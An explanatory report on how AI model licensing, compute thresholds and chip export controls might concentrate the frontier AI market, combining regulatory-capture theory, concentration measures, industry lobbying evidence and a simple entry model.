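# Regulatory capture, licensing and AI chip controls as routes to market concentration in frontier AI

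## Frontier models, AI chips, licenses and market concentration

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A small number of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build these models, using specialized chips that even fewer companies design. Governments now license, review or restrict both the models and the chips, usually on grounds of national security. A capable model could help an attacker break into computer systems or make a weapon, and a rival state could put the chips to military use. Critics argue that these rules could also leave a few large companies in control of the market. Some think the companies are deliberately seeking this outcome, while others think it would happen even if nobody wanted it.

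### What goes into a frontier model

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, name compute, data and talent as the key inputs. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Data is mostly text, code and images, some public and some under exclusive contracts. Talent is the scarce staff who know how to turn compute and data into a working system. Capital is also a key input, because all of this costs money long before any customer pays.

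Frontier AI developers spend heavily on compute, and OpenAI alone has committed to spend around $50 billion on it in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, measures compute in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same peak computing power. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025, when OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges around these estimates are wide, and DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI's fleet of chips alone drew about 1.9 gigawatts, roughly as much as 1.5 million American homes use.

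Developers use that compute for training and inference. In training, the developer runs data through the model repeatedly and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the output improves. The result is a file. Inference means using that file to answer a request, which costs money every time. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training. Epoch AI found that, in 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments and a smaller part to final training runs. A compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a legal duty applies, therefore misses most of what a newcomer has to pay for if it counts only the final run.

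Training is also the reason this industry would tend toward few firms with no regulator in sight. As *AI and the Economy* (2026) sets out, the developer pays a large cost up front and then serves each further user cheaply, so average cost falls as output grows. Write *F* for the up-front cost, *c* for the cost of serving one user and *q* for the number of users:

average cost per user = *F*/*q* + *c*

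Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on equally good models. One has 10 million users and must recover $100 from each of them on top of *c*. The other has 200 million and must recover $5. The smaller firm is no worse at its work, but it has to charge more or lose money. (A compliance cost that does not grow with the number of users goes into *F* too, which is where regulation enters the story.)

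Korinek and Vipra found in late 2024 that the top models were near substitutes and that prices barely covered the variable cost of serving users. Economists call this pattern Bertrand competition, in which sellers of the same thing undercut each other until the price equals the cost of one more unit. At that price nothing is left over to pay for *F*, so a firm depends on investors or a rich parent company. A price war among many developers can therefore be an early stage of a market with few, though it need not be. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023 and which is now part of SpaceX, had a model in the top three within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter the market.

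A developer's choice between keeping a trained model closed and releasing its weights makes a large difference to everyone else. A closed model stays on the provider's servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The provider can monitor the traffic, refuse a customer, and alter or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters others can download, run and modify, whether or not its data and code are public. The developer cannot withdraw copies that others have already downloaded. Open weights also permit local use, which means running the model on hardware the user owns or controls, such as a laptop for a small model or a hospital's own servers for a large one.

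The economic case for open release is strong because one person's copy of a model takes nothing from another's, so Korinek and Vipra treat zero as the best price for consumers once a model exists. Open release can also benefit the developer. Meta gave away its early Llama models partly because it makes its money from advertising and partly because it had entered the market late, with a model below the frontier that it would have struggled to sell. However, Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech in which closed models account for about 80 percent of use and 96 percent of revenue. Open-weight models probably matter more as a limit on competitors' prices than as a business.

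### The supply chain

The chip designers are at the top. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose chips make up the large majority of the world's AI compute. Nvidia is far ahead of the others that sell to outside customers. The OECD's June 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* put Nvidia's 2023 share of the market for graphics processors (GPUs) at 90 percent.

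Most of these designers own no factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the advanced chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. High fixed costs and long development times protect both companies from competitors.

The next layer down is the owners of data centers, above all the hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large cloud data centers worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad. Other companies will find it hard to close the gap by spending, since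 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) shows hyperscaler capital expenditure on course for $770 billion in 2026.

Model developers are next in the chain. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. As of May 2026, Epoch AI judged that most AI compute probably went to uses outside the leading developers, but expected their share to grow a good deal within a few years. The users at the bottom of the chain are companies that build applications on somebody's model, people who talk to a chatbot, and people who run an open-weight model themselves.

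Several firms work at more than one of these steps. Google designs chips, owns more of them than any other firm, rents some out, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its own products. Amazon designs chips, runs the largest cloud and supplies Anthropic. SpaceX trains models and rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its competitors. Microsoft runs the second-largest cloud and holds about 27 percent of OpenAI.

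*Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) shows that stakes of that last kind mostly escape merger law. Since late 2023, competition authorities in four jurisdictions have looked at eight deals between AI labs and large technology companies and placed nearly all of them outside merger control. The British authority found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it, and merger law depends on that difference. A company that supplies compute to a rival can also learn a good deal about the rival's plans from its compute bills.

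### Kinds of permission, and where a rule can bite

Rules that require AI companies to deal with officials differ greatly in what they let a government stop, though people often call them all "licensing."

| Instrument | What the company must do | What the government can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Put its name and basic facts on an official list | Operating off the list |
| Notification | Report an event, such as a large training run or a release | The event itself only if the law adds a waiting period or a separate power to prohibit |
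| Audit | Let an outsider check its conduct against a standard | Whatever the law attaches to a failed audit, sometimes nothing beyond bad publicity |
| License | Obtain a yes before acting | The activity itself, for any applicant it refuses or keeps waiting |
| Export license | Obtain a yes before sending goods or technology abroad | The shipment abroad, while sales at home stay free |

If an official does not reply for a year, a company that only had to notify the government can go ahead anyway, while one that needs a license must wait, still paying for its staff and data center. A register from which an official may strike a company at will is effectively a license, whatever the statute calls it. A formally voluntary approval is also a de facto license if companies cannot safely do without it, perhaps because the same government is a large customer or could make trouble for them in other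 ways.

These instruments can attach at three points: the model, the chip and the rented computing service.

A rule that targets a model applies to its training or release. It can also work after release if the model is closed, because the provider can still change or withdraw it, but a rule on an open-weight model is useful only before the weights are published.

Chips are the easiest of the three to control because they are physical, countable and come from very few sources. American export rules sort them by total processing performance, a measure of speed. Restricting chips affects everyone downstream, including people who only want to run models at home.

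A rule on rented computing works through the cloud provider, which can refuse or cut off a customer. It is usually a know-your-customer rule, which requires the provider to identify customers and keep or report records about them. Such a rule doesn't affect people who own their chips, and it affects the leading developers unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing, while Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use chips their parent companies own, so there is no outside customer to identify.

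In all three cases, control is easier when the government has only a few firms to oversee. It can watch five cloud companies but would struggle to watch five thousand. An official who cares mainly about security therefore has some reason not to worry about concentration.

### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. It ranges from near 0, for a market of many small firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. American antitrust agencies generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, 2024).

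Cloud infrastructure makes a good worked example, because the analysts at Synergy Research Group publish shares for it. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports 26 percent for Amazon, 19 for Microsoft and 16 for Google in the third quarter of 2026. Oracle and Alibaba have 4 each, SpaceX 3, three firms 2 each and twelve firms about 1 each. Then:

26² + 19² + 16² + 2 × 4² + 3² + 3 × 2² + 12 × 1² = 676 + 361 + 256 + 32 + 9 + 12 + 12 = 1,358

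The remaining tenth of the market belongs to small firms that add at most about 10 points to the total. So the market is moderately concentrated, and the three leaders account for 1,293 of the points. A year earlier they had 29, 20 and 13 percent, which contributed 1,410 points. Their combined share hardly changed (62 percent, then 61), but the index fell because Google gained the share that Amazon lost, which made the three more equal.

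If a rule drove out everyone except these three, and they divided the customers in proportion to their present size, their shares would be about 43, 31 and 26 percent, and the index would be near 3,475.

Measured concentration depends heavily on how one defines the market. Nvidia's 90 percent share of GPUs puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for that market at 8,100 or more. But the GPU market excludes chips such as Google's, which Google long built only for its own use and which have a combined capacity of almost 4 million H100-equivalents. The index also counts Microsoft and OpenAI as unrelated firms. Nobody can calculate it properly for frontier models because, as the OECD notes, data on market shares are hard to get.

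The OECD identified the cheapest available language model at each level of quality, and calls the line through these models the AI Economic Frontier. The number of developers on that line rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and developers stay on it for only a few months. The number of developers of language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding grew from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent. The OECD nonetheless considers the market highly oligopolistic, with high entry costs, and expects the structural risks to grow.

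These findings are more compatible than they may seem, because a few firms can compete hard with each other while the cost of joining them keeps rising. The OECD's frontier can include a cheap model of middling quality, so the eight developers on it are not necessarily all at the highest capability, which is where security rules mostly apply. A lower price per token (the word fragment by which providers bill) also need not mean a lower bill, since AI agents use far more tokens per task. The figures are good evidence that entry was possible up to the spring of 2026, but weaker evidence about entry at the highest capability.

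### Two versions of the claim

The claim that AI controls concentrate the market can mean two things.

The first version is regulatory capture, in which an industry deliberately uses its influence to steer regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The OECD lists capture among the risks, warning that dominant firms active at several layers could gain undue influence over the rules. Showing capture requires evidence of what a company asked officials for, whether the rule changed as a result, and whether the change served the company at the expense of the rule's stated purpose. A request for regulation is not enough to show capture, since the company may be right about the danger.

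In the second version, nobody needs to intend market concentration. Officials write a rule for security reasons, but it creates a barrier to entry (a cost, delay or prohibition that keeps new firms out) that large firms overcome more easily than small ones. The evidence for this is costs, waiting times, and counts of firms that entered, left or never tried. A company can lobby against such a rule, lose, and still end up with fewer competitors.

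Both versions have to account for economies of scale. If only three developers remain in 2030 under a licensing regime, that would not prove that licensing caused the concentration, because economies of scale (*F*/*q*) also favor fewer firms. Showing that licensing was responsible requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the rule, or at least identifying particular firms that the rule kept out but that could have afforded to compete.

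## How regulation can come to serve the companies it governs

Economies of scale would push frontier AI toward a few firms even without regulation, so anyone who suspects regulatory capture has to explain what a large company would still gain from a rule. Economists have offered several answers since 1971, mostly by studying older industries such as oil, trucking and airlines.

### Why a company might want rules

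The best-known answer comes from George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, began with the one resource that a government has and even the largest company lacks, which is the power to coerce. An industry can ask the government to use that power in its favor by paying a subsidy, keeping out new firms, holding back substitute products or fixing prices. A subsidy may sound best, but it attracts newcomers who then take a share of it. A limit on entry doesn't have that problem. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry, and he thought that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation they live under. (Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.)

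Consumers rarely fight back, because each of them loses too little to make it worth learning about the rule. Stigler estimated that American oil import quotas cost $5 billion a year or more, a large sum to the refiners but only about $25 per American. Customers are more likely to resist when they are few and organized. Veterinarians, for example, sell largely to livestock farmers, and Stigler found that states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later. He admitted that his evidence was thin, and more than half the coefficients in his study of licensed occupations were statistically insignificant. The point still matters for AI, because frontier developers' customers include banks, drug companies and software firms with their own lobbyists.

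Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, corrected this picture in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). He put a politician in the middle who wants support from consumers as well as from the industry. Let *p* be the price that the regulator allows, π(*p*) the industry's profit at that price, and *S*(*p*, π) the politician's support, which falls when consumers pay more and rises when the industry earns more. The politician chooses the price at which

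∂*S*/∂*p* + (∂*S*/∂π) × π′(*p*) = 0

Here ∂*S*/∂*p* is the support that a slightly higher price loses among consumers, and the rest is the support it gains from the industry. At the price a monopolist would choose, profit peaks, so π′(*p*) is zero and a further increase would lose consumers' support without gaining any from the industry. The politician therefore sets a lower price. Companies get some protection, but less than they would like, and other groups get a share too. Stigler had seen signs of this in the oil quotas, which gave the smallest refineries 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. This kind of politics could easily produce an AI license with generous exemptions for start-ups, so the exemptions alone wouldn't rule out lobbying for protection.

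Peltzman later softened Stigler's thesis further. According to the Conversable Economist blog post *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he points out that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their administrative costs were high, and many smaller banks left the market.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. A company that sells below cost to ruin a competitor loses money now and can only hope to recover it later. If it raises the competitor's costs instead, it can profit at once, even if the competitor stays in the market. It can accept higher costs itself as long as the market price rises by more than its average cost.

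Suppose again that two developers have equally good models, one with 10 million users and the other with 200 million, and that a rule costs each of them $100 million a year in tests, lawyers and security. The rule costs the smaller firm $10 per user and the larger firm 50 cents. If some small developers then cut back or give up, and the price rises by $1 per user, the larger firm takes in an extra $200 million and gains $100 million after the cost of the rule, while the smaller firm takes in an extra $10 million and loses $90 million. If the rule exempts small firms, however, they have no new cost to pass on, so the price probably stays the same and the larger firm loses $100 million. The exemptions a company proposes are therefore better evidence of its motives than the fact that it asked for a rule.

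A rule like this still needs enough political support to pass. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) describes where that support comes from. When Bruce Yandle went to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would get rid of them. His example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, which let politicians vote for them in good conscience, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down the legal competition for a day.

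Yandle also noticed that officials prefer simple, uniform rules because they are easy to enforce and leave little room for mistakes. That probably helps explain the appeal of a compute threshold, which replaces a hard judgment about how dangerous a model is with a single number.

In Yandle's story, the moral and commercial backers of a rule are different people. A frontier developer can be both, with staff who sincerely fear the technology and investors who would like fewer competitors. A rule that reduces competition benefits the investors whether or not the staff are sincere, but that doesn't make the danger any less real.

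### How anyone could prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that people diagnose capture far too readily. One example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney expected the new railroad commission to adopt the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only that a lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted capture.

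Stigler's own method has a similar weakness. He wanted to infer a law's purpose from its effects by asking who gained and who lost. But nearly every rule benefits somebody, so a search for winners will almost always find some. Carpenter and Moss set a much higher standard of proof. The critic must state what the public interest is, in a form that others could disprove, and show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest. The critic must also show that the industry pushed for this change deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

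This standard is hard to meet. Wallach, who reviewed the book, notes that its editors, Carpenter and Moss, admit that probably no case satisfies it without controversy. The closest they found was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the American airline business until the government abolished it. They accept that they may miss some real cases, because they think false alarms are the more common mistake. A failure to prove capture in AI is therefore only weak evidence that it has not happened.

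Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, an industry's influence has made a rule worse than it could have been, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule, or with a completely new rule and agency. In the book's conclusion, they suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. Suppose an AI licensing system prevents $10 billion of harm a year and costs users $4 billion in higher prices, $2 billion of which is due to lobbying. That system is weakly captured, because repealing it would cost the public a net $6 billion a year, while removing only what the lobbyists added would save $2 billion.

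### Channels of influence in AI

The most detailed interviews on how AI companies influence American policy took place in January and February 2024, when no authority in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) report these 17 interviews in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. Six were with American civil society groups and funders, five with academics and researchers, two with a current and a former congressional staffer, and four with people at European and British think tanks. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

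| Channel | Interviews, of 17 | Examples the experts gave |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning that rules would cost America its race with China; offering a company's own safety policy as a model for law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, lobbying through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university labs; giving researchers computing power they could not afford |
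| Information management | 9 | Keeping details of models and training data from officials |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to famous executives and to "builders" |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles, events held jointly with news outlets |

Companies gain much of this influence through their expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes lawmakers who know they lack technical knowledge and turn to experts, most of whom work at the dominant companies and have a stake in the result. An official who wants to set a compute threshold, for example, will probably have to ask the developers how much compute a dangerous model takes. A former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study compared arguing with AI companies over technical details to arguing with the military over its own statistics. Wei and colleagues also stress that regulators need this knowledge, and that influence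 becomes capture only when the resulting rule unjustly puts private interests ahead of public ones.

People also move between government and industry. Two of the experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who co-founded the French AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have covered it. Another recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had gone to work for Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. One expert expected more such moves once rules existed, because the people who had written them would be in great demand.

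Companies can also gain by helping to write technical standards. Yandle traced this practice to the London weavers of the thirteenth century, who got a clause into the Magna Carta that required all cloth in the realm to have the dimensions they already used. An AI developer whose internal safety procedure becomes law benefits in the same way, because it already complies and its competitors have to change. The former staffer suspected that some large companies support regulation for this reason, since they could avoid new spending on compliance while their competitors had to come up to the same level. This is Salop and Scheffman's theory applied to AI, though it was one person's guess about motives.

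Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted that it mattered. One said that developers were not yet trying to build barriers because they hadn't turned their models into successful products. That reason no longer holds, since the leading developers now have very large revenues. The other thought that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is still a good argument at the frontier, where $100 million in compliance costs adds little to the cost of entry. It is much weaker for a university or small company that wants to publish a modest open-weight model, because its legal costs could exceed its training costs.

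Most of the experts worried about having no rules or rules that were too weak, and most did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and not random. The counts show in how many interviews experts treated a channel as important, but not how often companies used it or whether any rule changed as a result.

### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) attempts to measure capture from news coverage. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months and drew up a list of 27 capture mechanisms in five categories. The researchers then labeled these mechanisms in 100 articles, 25 taken at random from the experts' own collection and 75 from Reuters. All were published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 instances,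 and only 11 articles contained none.

These numbers depend heavily on judgment and on the choice of articles. Two people labeled each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped labels they couldn't agree on, which is reasonable but leaves the total fairly uncertain. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' collection and 3 percent of those from Reuters, while the revolving door appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively.

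The definition is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss would accept. The 27 mechanisms include promoting a technology without evidence and complaining in public about unfair rules, neither of which requires any policy to change. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent of capture or connect the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes, so the data can't support their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

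Their data are more useful as a record of what industry and its allies argue. They contain 11 recurring narratives, the most common being that regulation stifles innovation (16 percent of the articles) and that it creates red tape (15 percent). All 11 are arguments for fewer, later or softer rules. A company that asked for a strict license to keep out competitors would hardly show up in this count, though it would be the clearest case of what Stigler described. Finding such a company requires looking at what particular firms asked for and comparing successive drafts of the rule.

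### What the companies asked for

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed licensing the same month. OpenAI, a market leader, was asking the government to control entry to its market, much as Stigler would have predicted.

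But Altman also told the senators that regulation should not slow down smaller companies and open-source projects. A week later, in *Governance of superintelligence*, he and two colleagues wrote that people should be free to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licenses or audits. By the arithmetic above, a license with that exemption costs the leaders money but doesn't burden their small competitors. It only becomes a barrier when a newcomer gets close to the frontier, which is also when the newcomer starts to threaten OpenAI. The exemption is therefore evidence against the crudest charge, that OpenAI wanted to crush start-ups, but only weak evidence against the subtler charge that it was content to have many small competitors as long as few became large.

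OpenAI's record on other rules, before and after the testimony, fits neither version well. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, an undated forum post, describes the company lobbying the European Union to keep its GPT models out of the AI Act's "high risk" class, which carries strict duties. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from the developers of the largest models, arguing that such rules should be federal. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that a European-style system of prior approval would be "disastrous." OpenAI thus called for a license when no legislature was close to creating one, but resisted binding rules that were much closer to adoption. Wei and colleagues found this to be common, with many companies supporting regulation in public but being far less enthusiastic in private. A company that badly wanted a license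 to keep out competitors would probably have kept asking for one.

Anthropic is a harder case because it has backed bills. It asked for changes to SB 1047 and then, in August 2024, said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a milder California law that makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. The following month David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

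Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers and that SB 53 exempted smaller firms. Most of the law's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks's charge looks weak for this law. Anthropic asked for it and it passed, but its costs fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors, and Sacks did not show that making safety policies public harms the public interest. The charge would be more plausible for Anthropic's support of tight limits on chip exports, because those limits directly hurt its Chinese competitors.

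The companies' warnings of danger have drawn the same suspicion. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points to their timing, as big American labs are warning of risk just when cheaper Chinese open-weight models are eroding their commercial edge. The labs do have a conflict of interest, because a rule against releasing dangerous weights would remove the product that holds down their prices. But the timing is poor evidence of motive, because better open-weight models would give a lab reason to issue warnings now whether it feared the danger or the competition. Some of the warnings predate the commercial interest, which is stronger evidence about motive. Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that governments should regulate the development of machine intelligence beyond the human level. Scientists with no stake in any of these companies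 have given similar warnings, which officials can give more weight for that reason.

The accusers have interests too. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of lobbying for rules that would shut down open research. Meta was giving away its Llama models and stood to lose from any limit on open release. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has dismissed Amodei's warnings and argued for developing AI in the open, sells chips and benefits from having more buyers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in start-ups that a licensing requirement could delay. Wei and colleagues listed several accusations of capture from people in the industry, including LeCun and the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen, that seemed to serve the accusers' interests. These interests don't make the accusers wrong, but they do mean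 that the industry is split, and that a developer seeking a licensing law would face the kind of organized opposition that Stigler expected to weaken or delay such laws.

### The money behind lighter rules

The AI industry has put most of its political effort into seeking fewer rules. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent in 2023, with industry hiring 85 percent of them. A congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Also in 2023, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology, and one expert reported that many elected officials took the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

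The sums grew before the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It campaigns for a single, light federal framework in place of state laws. Its main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Brockman had co-written *Governance of superintelligence* two years earlier. Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

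This spending is good evidence against the claim that the AI industry as a whole is trying to obtain a licensing system. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence (2025)*, which opposes a central AI regulator, observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules but seldom sought new ones to keep out competitors. The spending is weaker evidence about any single company, because one developer can want a barrier that all the others oppose. It is also weak evidence about barriers that nobody intended.

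Lobbying for lighter rules can also be capture. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers any case in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest, and they call capture "corrosive" when it isn't aimed at keeping competitors out. Wei and colleagues also include companies that lobby to weaken rules. Someone who accuses Leading the Future of capture still has to show that its spending changed a law and left the public worse off, just as Sacks would have to show of Anthropic.

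Weak rules do not necessarily help small companies either. Apart from efforts to shape public debate, the category Birhane and colleagues found most often was breaking existing laws, including antitrust law, or interpreting them in self-serving ways. A single federal framework would spare a start-up the cost of following many different state laws. It would also free OpenAI, Google and Meta from whichever state law was strictest on them, even if that law already exempted the start-up.

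## How a license to build or release a model raises barriers to entry

A developer that needs a license has to spend money on the application, wait for an answer, risk a refusal, and depend on the judgment of whoever sets the standard. These burdens fall on incumbents too, but they are usually heavier for a newcomer.

### What a license costs a newcomer and an incumbent

Applying for a license requires tests, documents, lawyers and secure computer systems. Most of this expense is part of the up-front cost *F*. The leading developers already employ safety staff and publish their risk procedures, so they have paid for part of the application before any law requires it. A newcomer has to pay the full amount before it has any sales.

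An incumbent keeps selling its previous model while officials review its new one, but a newcomer often has nothing else to sell. If the newcomer has $180 million in the bank and spends $30 million a month on staff and rented chips, a two-month review uses up a third of its money.

The risk of being refused a license can deter investors. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and would then earn $1.2 billion after running costs. If officials refuse one application in ten, the expected earnings are $1.08 billion, which still covers the cost of training. If they refuse one in five, the expected earnings fall to $960 million and the project is no longer worth starting. A company with many models can absorb an occasional refusal, but a single refusal may put a newcomer with one model out of business.

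Refusing a license before training would save the developer most of the billion it would lose if it were refused before release. But officials can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a license to train would probably depend on the applicant's procedures and reputation, which favors established companies.

Assessors' discretion is the hardest burden to quantify, because there is no agreed measure of how safe a model has to be. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill that would create federal oversight of the largest models, uses a standard of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest assessors could easily disagree about that. An incumbent that has been through several assessments knows what the assessors accept, and may have invented the tests they use.

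The same bill doesn't count dangerous information against a model if the public can already get it elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model. A newcomer therefore couldn't defend its model by showing that a competitor's gives the same answers. The exception has a good security reason, since otherwise every release would weaken the standard for the next one, but it gives some advantage to companies that release first.

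### How many firms a market can hold

A standard economic model shows how the fixed cost of a license affects the number of firms. Let the market price be *P* = *a* − *Q*, where *Q* is the total amount that all firms sell and *a* is the price at which nobody would buy. Each unit costs *c* to supply, and each firm pays *F* to be in the market at all. A firm that sells *q* earns (*a* − *Q* − *c*) × *q* before its fixed cost. It chooses *q* to make this as large as possible, taking the other firms' sales as given, which leads to

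*a* − *c* − *Q* − *q* = 0

If *n* equal firms all do this, then *Q* = *nq*, and each sells (*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1). The price exceeds the unit cost by the same amount, so each firm earns

((*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1))²

before *F*. New firms enter as long as this covers *F*, so entry stops near

*n* = (*a* − *c*)/√*F* − 1

rounded down to a whole firm. With equal firms, the HHI is 10,000/*n*. The table sets *a* − *c* at 100 and tries three kinds of market.

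| *F* without the license | *F* with the license | Number of firms | HHI | Price above unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 9, then 4 | 1,111, then 2,500 | 10, then 20 |
| 20 | 41 | 21, then 14 | 476, then 714 | 4.5, then 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,021 | 2, then 2 | 5,000, then 5,000 | 33.3, then 33.3 |

In the first market, the license quadruples the fixed cost and more than half the firms disappear. In the other two it costs the same 21 units, but it removes a third of the firms where entry is cheap and none where entry is expensive. Paperwork therefore matters little at the frontier, where training already costs a fortune, and a great deal for smaller developers if the rule covers them. (Whole numbers make this a little untidy. Two firms can survive up to an *F* of 1,111, so a market that was already at 1,100 would lose one of them to the same 21 units.)

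A license doesn't necessarily benefit the companies that remain. In the first market, each of the four remaining firms earns 400 and pays 400 in fixed costs, so it is no better off than before. It gains only if the license costs newcomers more than incumbents. Suppose four incumbents already meet the standard and still have a fixed cost of 100, while a newcomer would have to pay 400. A fifth firm would earn only 278 before its fixed cost, so it stays out, and each incumbent keeps a profit of 300. The difference in cost between incumbents and newcomers is therefore a better sign of a protective rule than the total cost.

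The model assumes that all firms sell the same product at the same unit cost, choose quantities rather than prices, face linear demand, and know what they will earn. Real developers differ in quality and often compete on price. If firms with identical products competed on price, the market would hold even fewer of them.

The model may make a license look worse than it is because it leaves out two possible benefits. First, demand rises if buyers trust licensed AI models more. If that raises *a* − *c* from 100 to 120, a market with a fixed cost of 400 supports five firms instead of four. Second, the license may prevent an attack. Because the model's units are arbitrary, it shows which markets are sensitive to a license but not how large the effect is. Estimating the size requires measurements from industries that governments have licensed.

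### What a month of delay costs

Unlike a fixed cost, a delay hurts a developer more in a fast-moving industry than in a slow one. If a model would lead its competitors for *L* months and a review takes *d* months, the developer loses *d*/*L* of its lead. A one-month review therefore takes away a quarter of a four-month lead, but only a twelfth of a year-long one. The OECD found that developers stay on its frontier of quality and price for only a few months, so the four-month case is probably closer to the truth for AI.

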